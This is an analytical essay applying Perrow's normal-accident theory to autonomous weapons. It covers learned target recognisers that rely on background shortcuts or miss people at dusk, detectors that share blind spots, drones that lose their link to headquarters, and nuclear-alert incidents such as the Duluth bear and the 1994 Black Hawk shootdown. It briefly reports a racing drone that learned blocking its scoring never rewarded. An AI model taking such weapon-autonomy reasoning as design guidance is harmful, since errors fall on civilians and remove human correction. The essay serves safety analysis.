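A cap on attacks limits the damage from a false target report but doesn't stop the weapon's software from producing one. In some recent drones, that software apparently learned to recognise targets from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Learning mainly moves a weapon along the horizontal axis of Perrow's chart, towards complexity, because it makes one part's behaviour harder to foresee. The time available to correct a mistake, which is a matter of coupling, depends on the rest of the weapon.

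### Rules and examples

The Patriot criteria that matched the Tornado were written rules, so the British board of inquiry could examine them and say what was wrong. A learned recogniser has no written rules to examine. Developers give a neural network thousands of labelled images, and a training program adjusts millions of internal numbers until the network's outputs mostly match the labels. Nobody can look up whether the resulting network uses turrets to recognise tanks.

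A learned controller determines how a weapon moves or when it acts. Developers usually train it by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions in a simulator, receives points for good results and gradually shifts towards the actions that score highest. The designers choose how points are awarded, then find out what behaviour that scoring produces.

Software built from written rules can also fail in unexpected ways. Scharre recounts how eight F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computers when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. Everyone knew about the date line, but no test had covered crossing it. Engineers can search the code for the line that caused such a failure. Because a neural network has no such line to find, developers add examples, retrain it and test again, without knowing what else the retraining has changed.

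In 2016 Scharre drew attention to a 2015 experiment in which neural networks labelled patterns resembling static or wavy lines as animals, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. In *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*, Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) claimed that the unobserved regions of a network's decision-making are "prone to normal accidents". However, the images in the 2015 experiment were artificial, and Feldman, Dant and Massey did not test their claim experimentally. Newer studies test the effects of ordinary changes in light, ground and sensors, which a weapon would meet even if no enemy tried to deceive it.

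### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

Machine learning most directly affects one of Perrow's marks of complexity, limited understanding. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained a network to identify 40 types of civilian vehicle in overhead radar images, and it was right 90.8 per cent of the time. Shaya then blanked out a square around every vehicle and retrained the network on what was left. It still identified the missing vehicle correctly 63.3 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for guessing, so something in the surrounding ground indicated the vehicle's type.

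That shortcut stops working when the ground changes. A network trained on images of sandstone and bare soil was 96.8 per cent accurate on new images from those places, but only 22.8 per cent accurate on images from factory, urban and woodland scenes. When Shaya hid everything but the vehicle, accuracy on the new scenes rose to 30.8 per cent, so the background had been causing some of the errors. A model already trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more.

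A change of sensor can do similar damage. In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on ship images from one radar satellite and tested them on images from another. One model called almost everything a cargo ship and recognised no tankers or fishing boats. It was still right 64.5 per cent of the time, because cargo ships made up 64.5 per cent of the images.

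The radar network is a worse case of limited understanding than Perrow's chemical process, because it passed its tests partly for a reason that would not hold elsewhere. An army that tested such a recogniser on its own training grounds could get excellent results and learn little about how it would perform in a foreign city.

### Confidence scores and empty screens

A confidence score is as easy to misread as the relief-valve light at Three Mile Island. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of object detectors, calls a detector calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80 of 100 detections scored 0.8 are correct. Detectors often become poorly calibrated when conditions differ from those in training.

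Objects that the network has never seen are a particular problem. A typical score measures how clearly one known label beats the others, even if none fits. In *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026) trained classifiers on 50 kinds of aircraft and then showed them 50 others. Of the unfamiliar aircraft that a classifier gave a known label with at least 90 per cent confidence, the system accepted 48 per cent as known types with an older network and 87 per cent with a stronger one. However, the stronger network also correctly recognised about five times as many of the familiar aircraft.

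When Awais and colleagues left tankers out of the training data, even the best model's confidence score did worse than chance at identifying tankers as unfamiliar. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a common training method leaves infrared detectors under-confident about tiny figures they have correctly detected.

A detector can also miss a person entirely, which leaves no score to misread. In *AegisBench*, Vinaykumar and Kamasani (2026) tested three detectors of different designs that search drone images for missing people. When they darkened daylight images to about a twentieth of their original brightness, comparable to dim dusk, none of the detectors found any of the 1,434 people in two test sets. On 300 real images taken at dusk or night, one detector found 2 of 759 people. Those images showed city scenes unlike its training images, so darkness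 may not have been the only cause.

A detector that misses everything in view shows its operator the same empty screen as one that has correctly searched an empty field. If a weapon used such a detector to check for civilians near a target, it would report that the area was clear even if civilians were there. An operator would at least notice a surge in false alarms, which glare raised from 33 to 655 for one detector on the same set of images.

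### Two detectors with the same blind spot

A natural remedy is to require two detectors to agree before the weapon attacks. As with two air defence radars, the benefit depends on whether their errors are independent. Suppose each detector mistakes 1 per cent of harmless vehicles for tanks. Both will misidentify the same vehicle in 0.01 per cent of cases if their errors are independent, but in 1 per cent if all the errors come from a shared blind spot, such as a type of fuel lorry that both mistake for a tank.

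Partial overlap is more likely than either extreme, and even a little makes joint false alarms much more common. If a tenth of each detector's false alarms come from a shared blind spot, that blind spot alone sets off both detectors for 0.1 per cent of harmless vehicles. Their other false alarms coincide by chance for about 0.008 per cent of harmless vehicles.

| Share of false alarms from a common blind spot | Harmless vehicles both call a tank, per 100,000 |
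|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| One tenth | about 108 |
| Half | about 500 |
| All | 1,000 |

If detectors share even a tenth of their errors, they agree on a wrong answer about eleven times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Adding more detectors doesn't necessarily help. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, point out that no voting rule can recover from an error that every detector makes. They propose measuring the overlap in errors object by object before deciding how the detectors should vote.

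Shared blind spots are common-mode connections in Perrow's sense, even though the detectors are not physically connected. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, trained several kinds of image classifier on the same data. Networks of the same kind tended to make the same errors, but their errors matched those of other kinds of model only weakly. Using different designs therefore helps to reduce shared errors, but the three detectors in the darkness test, all trained on images taken in good light, failed together despite their different designs.

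Feldman and colleagues called reliance on one leading model a predictable single point of failure. If two companies sold an army separate products built on the same public model, the army and the companies might not know how much the products' errors overlapped.

### Agents that learn from one another

Learned controllers can add feedback loops, another of Perrow's marks of complexity. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when an agent changes its behaviour, it also changes the situation that the agents around it are learning from.

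In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio trained pairs of small drones to race each other. A drone earned 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing one from behind and 50 for finishing a lap first, and it lost points for crashing. It earned no points for blocking, but in a real race the leading drone flew wide into a gate and forced its rival into the frame.

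The same drone then raced a much weaker opponent, which had been trained with a different scoring scheme and flew erratically outside the simulator. The better drone crashed in all three of their real races, twice when it was clearly ahead. Three races are a small sample, but they suggest that a weapon's own test record may not be enough to predict its behaviour. A rival's badly made drone could disrupt a well-made one by doing something the better drone's designers had never simulated.

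Agents trained together can also have trouble working with new partners. They often settle on arbitrary conventions, such as always passing each other on the left, that a new partner may not share. According to *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), they may fail to cooperate even with agents trained by the same method from different random numbers. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (2026) reports that scores fell drastically when agents trained by a standard method played the cooperative card game Hanabi with such partners.

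Agents trained separately can still work well together. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested a training method designed to prevent arbitrary conventions. They built 11 competent versions that differed in their programming details. Agents averaged 4.85 with partners from another version and 4.89 with partners from their own. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), simulated drivers that had trained separately also did about as well together as with copies of themselves.

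Allied armies could adopt such a method or train their drones together. Rival armies have no reason to do either, so the encouraging results give little reassurance about two opposing fleets in a strait.

### The case that learning makes weapons simpler

Four of Perrow's eight marks of complexity remain. Learning barely changes three of them, because it doesn't move equipment closer together, join subsystems or make spare parts harder to replace. It may reduce the fourth, interacting controls. Forty written rules form 780 pairs, any of which might conflict, and one learned model could replace all forty rules. The conflicts may persist inside the model, where nobody can read them, but a developer who has spent months untangling rules might reasonably prefer one component with a measured error rate.

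Better recognition also removes failures that would otherwise start accidents. A recogniser that could reliably tell a descending jet from a missile might have saved the Tornado, even if nobody understood how it worked. Competition also made the racing drones more dependable when they moved from the simulator to real flight. They crashed less often than drones that had trained alone, and their speed was closer to what it had been in the simulator.

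A third argument is that a network's mistake isn't enough to cause what Perrow calls a system accident. If a network mistakes a bus for a tank and the weapon fires, only one part has failed, so Perrow would call it a component failure accident, no matter how hard the network is to understand. A system accident requires several failures that interact in unexpected ways. For example, dusk might blind a detector that checks for civilians, a backup with the same weakness might appear to confirm its result, and an operator might take the empty screen as permission to attack. Machine learning supplies two of the hidden links in this example, the effect of dusk on the detector and the weakness the backup shares with it, but the accident also depends on the operator's decision.

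A learned recogniser therefore moves a lone munition from the linear side of the chart to about the middle, and somewhat past it over ground unlike its training images. Learned controllers that react to one another belong well inside the complex half. Neither makes a weapon more tightly coupled by itself. Feldman and colleagues would probably place both further towards the complex side. A manufacturer could reply that a recogniser adds hardly any complexity if the weapon is used only in conditions that engineers have tested.

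### Keeping a learned weapon within known conditions

That reply depends on the model staying the same after testing. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a fault called bursting in early controllers that adjusted themselves during use. A controller would run smoothly for a long time, suddenly start to oscillate, and then settle again. Its internal estimates had drifted during the smooth period because the information it received varied too little. Freezing a model before deployment prevents this drift, but then the weapon can't adapt when an enemy repaints its vehicles.

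Each update also needs a full new round of tests. Vinaykumar and Kamasani retrained their three detectors on moderately darkened images. The detectors then found between 6 and 19 per cent of people at the darkest level, but one got noticeably worse in 17 of 24 other conditions. On the real night images, the detector that had found 2 people found 4 after retraining.

Limits on operating conditions are easier to implement, and they work best when they don't rely on the network's own estimate of its reliability. A light meter can show when it is too dark for a drone's detector. Shaya suggests a similar rule for radar, based on the angle at which the sensor looks down at the vehicle. In one test, the network had been trained on images of 30 vehicle types at the test angle and of 10 others only from 45 degrees away. It recognised those 10 types 9 per cent of the time and labelled nearly 90 per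 cent of their images as one of the 30. Since the weapon's viewing angle is known, it could refer a target to a person whenever that angle is too far from the nearest training image.

Combining sensors that work on different principles reduces the overlap between their errors. A thermal camera, for example, doesn't need daylight. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) cites research in which combining different kinds of sensor improved detection in fog conditions that were absent from the training data. Hot pavements and engines can still cause errors in thermal detection, so engineers would need to measure how much the sensors' errors overlap.

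Run-time checks, which try to spot unfamiliar inputs during use, are less dependable. Awais and colleagues measured how far each image lay from the training examples in the network's internal representation. This measure identified unfamiliar tankers well in one set of images but no better than chance in the other. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), four trained versions of a radar classifier flagged between 48 and 92 per cent of the same vehicle images as unfamiliar. Chen and colleagues' own check cut the confident false acceptances from 87 to 7 per cent, but it also rejected 70 per cent of the aircraft the system was supposed to know.

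That many rejections are workable for a loitering munition if it circles while an operator reviews each one, but not for a ship's gun with a second and a half to stop a missile.

Designers can also keep the learned part small. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) describes a simulated fighter whose developers replaced one step in a written decision procedure with a learned one. People could still inspect the rest of the procedure. In a weapon, the learned step might steer the aircraft while written rules set where it may go and when it must hold fire.

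## Does acting without a link to headquarters loosen or tighten coupling?

Written rules matter most when a weapon has lost radio contact, because nobody can then send it new instructions. An enemy can jam the radio, and some munitions never had a link. One remedy is to let the onboard software select targets by itself. There are good arguments both that this loosens coupling and that it tightens it.

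### The case for looser coupling

If a drone needs an operator's approval for every attack, an enemy can stop it from attacking by jamming its radio. A drone that selects its own targets can continue without the radio link, so losing one link no longer disables every weapon that depended on it.

A weapon that needs no instructions from headquarters can't act on mistaken ones. Scharre recounts that on 17 April 1999, during the air war over Kosovo, two American F-15Es had orders to destroy a mobile radar in Serbia. One crew launched a weapon at coordinates supplied by the air operations centre, and an officer in the aircraft steered it using the infrared sensor in its nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The recording showed a Serbian Orthodox church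 and nothing anyone could positively identify as a radar.

The officer prevented a mistake at headquarters from leading to an attack on the church. Software searching for a radar might also have held fire because it found none, or it might have attacked something else nearby.

Finally, like a Harpy flying alone, a weapon out of contact with others can't pass its mistakes on to them.

A system's ability to act without headquarters can even take pressure off the leaders there. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) describes Perimeter, a Soviet system that officers would reportedly have activated in a crisis. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, it would check for contact with the General Staff. If no order to halt came within a set time, somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, authority to launch would pass to duty officers in an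 underground bunker. Former Soviet officers said the aim was to reassure Soviet leaders, who would feel less need to fire on an ambiguous warning if retaliation was certain anyway. Accounts differ on how automatic Perimeter was and whether it entered service.

Perimeter would have loosened the coupling between a doubtful warning and a launch order. But it would have tightened the coupling between an explosion and a launch, because a nuclear accident during a communications failure could have left the decision to launch to a few people in a bunker.

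### The case for tighter coupling

Horowitz and colleagues define slack as "time, visibility, and opportunity for human intervention". They argue that automation can reduce it because one action triggers the next directly and at machine speed. Scharre compares the person who approves each attack to a circuit breaker that halts trading when share prices fall too fast. If a faulty weapon makes a mistake, it cannot attack again without that person's approval.

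A long delay between launch and impact gives a system slack only if someone can use that time to intervene. Russia's Poseidon is a nuclear-armed torpedo with a reported top speed of 70 knots. Horowitz and colleagues calculate that it would need about 41 hours to reach New York from the Denmark Strait, between Greenland and Iceland. If nobody could recall it, two governments could agree to stop fighting on the first day and the torpedo would still arrive on the second.

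Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that operators rubber-stamp the machine's decisions when they have little time and trust it too readily. It also warns that they can't be relied on to notice when a targeting algorithm is confidently wrong in unfamiliar conditions. These are reasons to distrust autonomous weapons, but they also suggest that losing contact with a poor supervisor removes very little slack.

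Suppose a drone proposes 1,000 targets and ten of them are mistakes. If an attentive operator catches eight, two mistaken attacks remain, and losing that operator raises the number to ten. If the operator catches only one, the loss raises it from nine to ten. The Patriot crews of 2003, who had learned to trust their system, were probably closer to the second case.

### Another meaning of "tightly coupled"

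Some of the disagreement may only be about what "coupling" means. Hall (2017), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, quotes a 2015 Pentagon assessment that places autonomous systems on a spectrum "from tightly coupled to loosely coupled". The assessment uses these terms for how closely a machine works with people. A tightly coupled machine might alert a soldier to a threat or sort electronic emissions for an analyst. A loosely coupled one works without contact with people, like an aircraft that attacks where communications are jammed.

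Engineers use "loosely coupled" in a sense almost opposite to Perrow's. An engineer could apply the term to an aircraft that acts without a link to headquarters, because it can operate independently. A safety researcher following Perrow could agree on every fact about the aircraft and still call it tightly coupled, because nobody can correct it in time. A soldier who receives an alert can still doubt it, which is a form of slack that the aircraft lacks.

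### One jammed drone and its four links

Even in Perrow's sense of coupling, losing the radio can loosen some of a drone's links and tighten others. Suppose an army sends an armed drone to watch a road. When its software identifies an enemy vehicle, it sends a picture to headquarters and waits up to 60 seconds for an answer. The operator needs 15 seconds to check the picture, which leaves 45 seconds of slack. Then the enemy jams the radio, and the drone switches to a mode in which it attacks each target on its own, one second after identifying it.

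| Link | What loosens | What tightens |
|---|---|---|
| To headquarters | A breakdown or mistake there no longer affects the drone | Nobody there can correct the drone |
| To neighbouring drones | A false report can't spread | One jammer can make them all switch modes together |
| From sensor to trigger | Nothing | The 45 seconds of slack disappear |
| To the enemy's reaction | Jamming no longer stops the attack | The enemy has less time to react, and its jamming changes what the drone does |

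Jamming blocks both mistakes and corrections from headquarters. Suppose that over 100 patrols, headquarters would send two mistaken orders and six warnings about friendly troops on the road. Losing the link would prevent at most two accidents and could allow six. It would do less harm on balance if headquarters had poor information about the area, as it did about the Serbian church. But it would not remove mistakes that staff loaded into the drone before take-off, such as an outdated map.

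An army might also cut the link on purpose to keep hackers out. Horowitz and colleagues object that malicious software can still get in during maintenance, and that the army can no longer recall the weapon. Scharre calls cutting the link a strange choice because it makes a break-in somewhat less likely but potentially far more harmful.

False reports can't spread between disconnected weapons, but a flaw in shared software can still make them all fail. Suppose forty drones all mistake one type of bus for a troop carrier. With working radios, an operator who saw the first bus burn could stop the other thirty-nine drones. If a jammer covered the whole valley, the operator couldn't stop any of them.

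Local autonomy only tightens the coupling between sensor and trigger. A designer could make the jammed drone wait 60 seconds before firing, but this would restore only the time in Horowitz and colleagues' definition, not the visibility or the opportunity to intervene. The wait is useful if the drone does something during it, for example circling to view the vehicle from another side or trying the radio again.

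Horowitz and colleagues fear that a country facing faster weapons will worry that it could lose before it understands what is happening. It may then automate more of its own forces or give field commanders more authority. They note that acting at machine speed can give one side more time to think, but can still do harm if both sides do it. Jamming is a more immediate problem, because an enemy who jams a drone to protect a convoy also cuts off the person who might have refused to attack it.

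### What the drone does when the link drops

How far the jammed drone moves up Perrow's chart depends on instructions that somebody gave it in advance. Scharre describes three sets:

- **Fail-safe.** The drone attacks only targets that a person has already approved, and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming.
- **Fail-dangerous.** It still attacks only approved targets, but it may use limited lethal force to defend itself.
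- **Fail-deadly.** It may also attack new targets that it finds.

Under the fail-safe rule, a weapon that loses its link still acts on a human decision, but an older one. According to an article in Just Security, a weapon limited to fixed targets chosen by a person remains semi-autonomous even with no live communications. That works well for a bridge, which will be in the same place an hour later, but less well for a building that soldiers may have left and refugees may have entered since a person chose it as a target.

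A fail-safe drone sent against a bridge belongs on the linear side and in the lower half of the coupling axis, since most of its failures end in a wasted flight. The fail-deadly drone over the road belongs in the upper half, close to the top if friendly or civilian vehicles use the road. If it has a learned recogniser, it also belongs at least halfway along the complexity axis.

The fail-dangerous drone is harder to place on the chart because its coupling depends on what it meets. Alone over a desert, it differs little from the fail-safe drone. If it meets a rival's drone that follows the same rule, each might respond to the other's defensive move as if it were an attack. The two would then be tightly coupled, even though neither was authorized to attack first.

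Officers could object that a fail-safe drone lets the enemy win by jamming its communications, and they might consider that military failure the more serious one. Scharre concedes that a fail-deadly rule may sometimes pose less overall risk to friendly forces. He is more doubtful about offensive weapons that work entirely without people, because he thinks capable militaries will usually be able to keep some communications working.

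### Local control without a local person

Perrow thought that complex systems need local control and tightly coupled systems need central control, which creates a dilemma for systems that are both. Williams and Yampolskiy describe this dilemma as movement on his chart, where decentralising loosens coupling but adds complexity, and centralising reduces complexity but tightens coupling. A drone whose link to headquarters is jammed looks like an extreme case of decentralisation.

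Control of a drone without a link to headquarters is still highly centralised in one respect. Its responses come from software that a few people wrote or trained months earlier, and every drone of that type carries the same software. Unlike an operator at Three Mile Island, the drone can't depart from a procedure that makes no sense unless its designers provided for the case. It may therefore combine the weaknesses of centralised and decentralised control, because headquarters can't see or correct what is happening and nobody on the spot can set the instructions aside.

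The drone supplies some of what Perrow wanted from local operators. It is close to events, reacts quickly and doesn't get tired. But it may lack the ability to make sense of a situation nobody planned for. Petrov doubted the Soviet warning in 1983 partly because it showed only five missiles, and he knew, though not from the satellites, that an American first strike would involve far more. Scharre writes that an autonomous system in his place would have done whatever its programmers had told it to. A programmer could have added a rule to ignore very small attacks, but only after thinking of the problem, and an enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it.

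People on the spot can also misunderstand what is happening. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots identified the loss of airspeed readings within eleven seconds, while the aircraft was still flying normally. They then misread its behaviour and stalled it, and all 228 people on board died. They had local control and enough time at the start, but the aircraft's automation and displays made it hard to see what was wrong.

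Software may also get better at this. Scharre allowed in 2016 that a future machine with general intelligence might take the wider context into account, though he expected it to bring more serious dangers. AI is far more flexible now than when he wrote, so his contrast between adaptable people and rigid machines is less sharp. But a jammed drone can't reach a larger model in a data centre, so it can only use software that fits on its onboard computer.

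### Shared training and shared software

In Williams and Yampolskiy's summary, high reliability researchers answer Perrow's dilemma by arguing that reliable organisations leave decisions to the people closest to a problem but keep goals and safety culture highly centralised. Continuous training, often in simulators, helps people who are out of contact act in ways their colleagues would expect and approve of.

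Armies have a similar idea called mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and subordinates decide how to achieve it. *Organizational Systems Theory and Command and Control Concepts* (Shoults, 2013), a student paper at the US Army War College, uses Perrow's chart to work out when mission command suits an operation better than detailed orders. For complex, tightly coupled operations, Shoults recommends combining the two, so that trained subordinates react at once while a central commander makes sure that one unit's solution doesn't cause trouble for another. A drone whose link is jammed can still react at once, but a commander can't coordinate its actions with those of other units.

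Shoults also describes how the Israeli general Ariel Sharon moved from one style to the other during his 1967 attack on the Egyptian fortress of Abu-Ageila. Sharon kept close control of his forces until the defences began to give way, then switched to a prearranged plan that let subordinate commanders pursue the enemy on their own initiative. An army could program a drone to make a similar switch, requiring human approval near friendly troops and allowing autonomy beyond a certain line. Tying the switch to place or time would be safer than tying it to the loss of radio contact, because the enemy decides when to jam.

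Running the same software is a poor substitute for training together. Soldiers who trained together share a purpose but rarely make identical mistakes, so one may catch another's. Identical drones share only a set of responses, which may not serve the commander's purpose in a new situation.

Written limits can prevent some mistaken attacks. C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, automatically marks out a no-fire sector around each friendly aircraft. This turns a goal shared by every soldier at the base into a rule that a machine can follow. But the designers kept an operator to confirm that each target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way.

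Williams and Yampolskiy describe "practical drift", in which staff gradually depart from written procedures to work more efficiently. This loosens the system until an emergency suddenly requires close coordination that nobody is prepared for any longer. Machines have an advantage over trained people here, because software doesn't drift this way if engineers leave it unchanged. But the crews who launch the drones can still drift, and a drone that misses an update may follow different rules from the one beside it.

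Scharre prefers to move the human controller closer to the drone, into a nearby aircraft or vehicle. Jam-resistant radios have limited range and carry little data, but they could let that controller approve each target. The drone would no longer depend on a distant headquarters, and there would still be a pause between detecting a target and firing. The person using that pause would know the local situation, which is much closer to what Perrow meant by local control.

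A nearby controller using a short link would be in more danger than someone at headquarters, and that link could fail too. Even a drone that is supposed to fly home when it loses contact may not get there. Horowitz and colleagues cite an American RQ-170 stealth drone that crashed in Iran in 2011 as a reminder that such measures can't guarantee control.

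## How do alerts and crises change coupling?

An enemy's jammer can remove a drone's slack within a second. An order from the drone's own side can do the same to a whole fleet without any change in equipment, because raising the alert level usually changes who may fire, how soon they may fire and which units work together. A weapon network therefore has no single position on the coupling axis, and a score that is accurate in peacetime can be badly wrong in a crisis.

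### One boat at three alert levels

Suppose the navy gives the imaginary patrol boats in the strait less slack as a crisis worsens. In peacetime, a boat must hail a vessel for five minutes before it may fire. On alert, it fires 20 seconds after its software classifies a vessel as hostile, unless an operator on shore cancels the attack. Canceling takes 12 seconds. Under attack, the boat fires after five seconds, and the operator has to deal with two other boats first.

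| Setting | Time available | Time needed | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peace | 300 s | 12 s | 288 s |
| Alert | 20 s | 12 s | 8 s |
| Under attack | 5 s | 36 s | −31 s |

The navy chose the shorter delays, but the queue at the operator's desk was unplanned. Fear can also lengthen the time needed. The Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024), written three days after USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American jet, suggested that recent attacks had made the crew quick to treat any unidentified contact as hostile. This was a guess at the time, but the crew had mistaken the jet for a missile.

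On Perrow's chart, the boat moves from the lower half of the coupling axis almost to the top during an alert, and moves back when the alert ends. Its designers could say it has nearly five minutes of slack and its critics could say it has none, and both would be right, because the slack depends on whether there is an alert.

Alerts also tighten coupling by connecting activities that are normally separate. This happened in several incidents during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962.

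### The bear at Duluth

On 22 October, American forces went to DEFCON 3, the middle of five readiness levels. Air defence squadrons in the Midwest sent a third of their available interceptors, many carrying nuclear rockets, to other airfields so that a Soviet strike could not hit them all at their home bases.

Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at the air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the area. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, someone had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the klaxon that ordered pilots to take off. Sagan said in Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021) that the aircraft were already moving when an officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

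*The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, a history by the Air Force historians McMullen, Volan and colleagues, instead places the near-launch at Duluth, where a squadron failed to recognise the signal and got its aircraft moving as a precaution. That squadron also had aircraft at Volk Field, which may explain why the accounts differ. In both accounts, an alarm about an intruder nearly put nuclear-armed fighters in the air.

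In peacetime, pilots who heard the klaxon could have suspected a drill. But under DEFCON 3, commanders had sensibly stopped practice alerts to prevent confusion. According to a list of incidents by the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the Volk Field pilots knew this, so they believed that war had begun.

### A missile test during the crisis

Vandenberg Air Force Base in California tested long-range missiles and would also fire them in a war. When the Cuban missile crisis began, Strategic Air Command put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles there. At 4 a.m. on 26 October, the base launched the tenth over the Pacific because the test had been scheduled before the crisis. Sagan writes in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz, that nobody responsible had considered how the launch might look to Soviet intelligence.

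Once nine armed missiles stood beside the test missile at Vandenberg, a launch that would have meant very little to an observer in an ordinary month could have looked like the start of an attack. In *How Vandenberg Became a ‘One-Stop Shop for Peace Activists’*, Sagan told Bowlus that the launch was "mindlessness", though some people have called it a deliberate provocation.

Nobody knows whether Soviet intelligence noticed the American mistake. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) says that Moscow had no warning satellite in orbit in 1962. If that is right, the two sides were less tightly coupled than they would be today, because the Soviets couldn't see the mistake in time to react to it.

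The Air Force has since learned to postpone some Vandenberg tests, as it did during tension with North Korea in 2013 and with Russia in 2022. In November 2025 it went ahead with a test scheduled years earlier, although President Trump had just called for a return to nuclear testing and the launch made some people anxious.

### Two false warnings in one day

Just before 9 a.m. on 28 October, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile from Cuba would land near Tampa, Florida, at 9.02. They had been running a tape that simulated such an attack when a real satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. Officers learned that the warning was false when 9.02 passed without an explosion. Had the missile been real, they would have finished checking too late, so the slack was negative.

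According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list, the crisis had weakened the usual checks. Radars that should have covered the same area were not operating, and the staff who normally told Moorestown about passing satellites had other work during the crisis. In the false alarm of November 1979, by contrast, officers could check the display against working satellites and radars.

That afternoon, a radar station at Laredo, Texas, which had only just begun operating, reported another satellite as two missiles over Georgia. NORAD's staff thought the report came from Moorestown, which they trusted more, and Moorestown did not contradict it. Again, the lack of any reported impact helped show that the alarm was false. Engineers had hurried new stations into service to improve the warning system, but headquarters couldn't yet tell their reports apart.

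Elsewhere in the same air defence system, the regional headquarters responsible for Duluth had cancelled its exercises because the thought of someone mistaking a simulation for an attack was "too horrible to contemplate", as McMullen and colleagues put it. It resumed simulated training on 14 November, after working out how to keep the simulations separate from the live picture.

### Bombers that nobody expected

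The alert also joined two commands that had planned separately. Strategic Air Command dispersed its bombers to protect them from a first strike, but the people at the receiving airfields had made no arrangements for them. Eight B-47s landed at Duluth on 23 October as "a complete surprise" to the airport and the National Guard unit there. Others arrived unannounced at Milwaukee and at airfields that already held dispersed interceptors.

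A worse gap concerned the bombers' routes. If war had come, the bombers would have flown out through American air defences, whose crews needed to know the routes to let them pass. McMullen and colleagues report that the defenders did not have complete route information until early November, after the most dangerous days. The missing information hardly mattered in peacetime, but each bomber's safety would have depended on it in a war.

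Sagan concludes that the military learned very little from these incidents, which slightly understates its record. Duluth changed its klaxon system, and after a test launch from Florida briefly worried staff at Moorestown on 26 October, officers ordered that radar sites be notified of future tests. These changes fixed faults that had already occurred, but they didn't address the way an alert creates new ones. During another DEFCON 3 alert in October 1973, mechanics repairing a klaxon at a base in Michigan accidentally set off the alarm, and bomber crews started their engines before the duty officer recalled them.

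None of these incidents started a war, so a defender of the system can cite them as evidence that the checks work. Sagan calls this "the catch 22 of close calls", a phrase that a Hudson Institute paper quotes in discussing how hard false alarms are to interpret. The argument is fairly strong for Duluth, where officers stopped the aircraft, but weaker for Vandenberg, where no check came into play.

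### Practical drift over northern Iraq

The Cuban incidents happened soon after an alert changed people's routines. Scott Snook, an American army officer and organisational scholar, described a slower process in *Friendly Fire* (2000), his study of an accident over northern Iraq.

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15s enforcing a no-fly zone shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing all 26 people on board. TWZ's *Tragic friendly fire incidents are nothing new in modern air warfare* ranks it as the deadliest such loss involving American military aircraft since the Cold War. The weather was clear, and the fighters had flown past the helicopters to inspect them. A radar aircraft was controlling both flights. (Perrow summarises the case in *Accidents, Normal* but wrongly places it over northern Iran in 1991.)

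The accident is Snook's main example of practical drift, the gradual departure from written procedures. Units rarely depend closely on one another, so each can usually adapt the rules to its own work without harming anyone. When something suddenly requires them to coordinate, each assumes the others are still following the written rules.

Over time, the helicopter unit had come to work largely apart from the rest of the operation. According to *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, headquarters staff did not regard it as part of the combined force and had never set up a procedure for telling the air commanders about its flights. The unit's commander telephoned a senior officer about the mission the night before the accident. The fighters' daily orders contained no details of the flight, and the controller on the radar aircraft didn't pass any on, as The National Interest's *Tragedy* describes.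 The F-15 pilots did not know that friendly helicopters were in the area they had come to clear.

A planning meeting should have caught this. The Los Angeles Times' *Elaborate Safety Measures Failed to Avert Disaster* reported that a general said shortly after the accident that the crews should have been "tied in tightly" by a meeting the day before, and that it was safe to assume the meeting had taken place. Even then, he was describing what the rules required rather than what people had done.

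As long as helicopters and fighters kept out of each other's way, these gaps did no harm. Perrow notes that one sortie in more than 1,000 went wrong. Once the fighters found the helicopters, the lives on board depended on information that no one had arranged to share. Snook's account goes beyond the two pilots' misreading of a helicopter's shape to explain why nobody corrected it.

### When the software doesn't drift

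Autonomous weapons depend on information from people who can drift, and unchanged software will go on assuming that they haven't.

Suppose the patrol boats treat any vessel missing from a daily list as unknown. An officer is supposed to add the navy's supply boat each morning. In peacetime the patrol boats only report unknown vessels, and the regular operator recognises the supply boat and clicks "ignore". After a few months, the officer stops updating the list because leaving the supply boat off never causes trouble.

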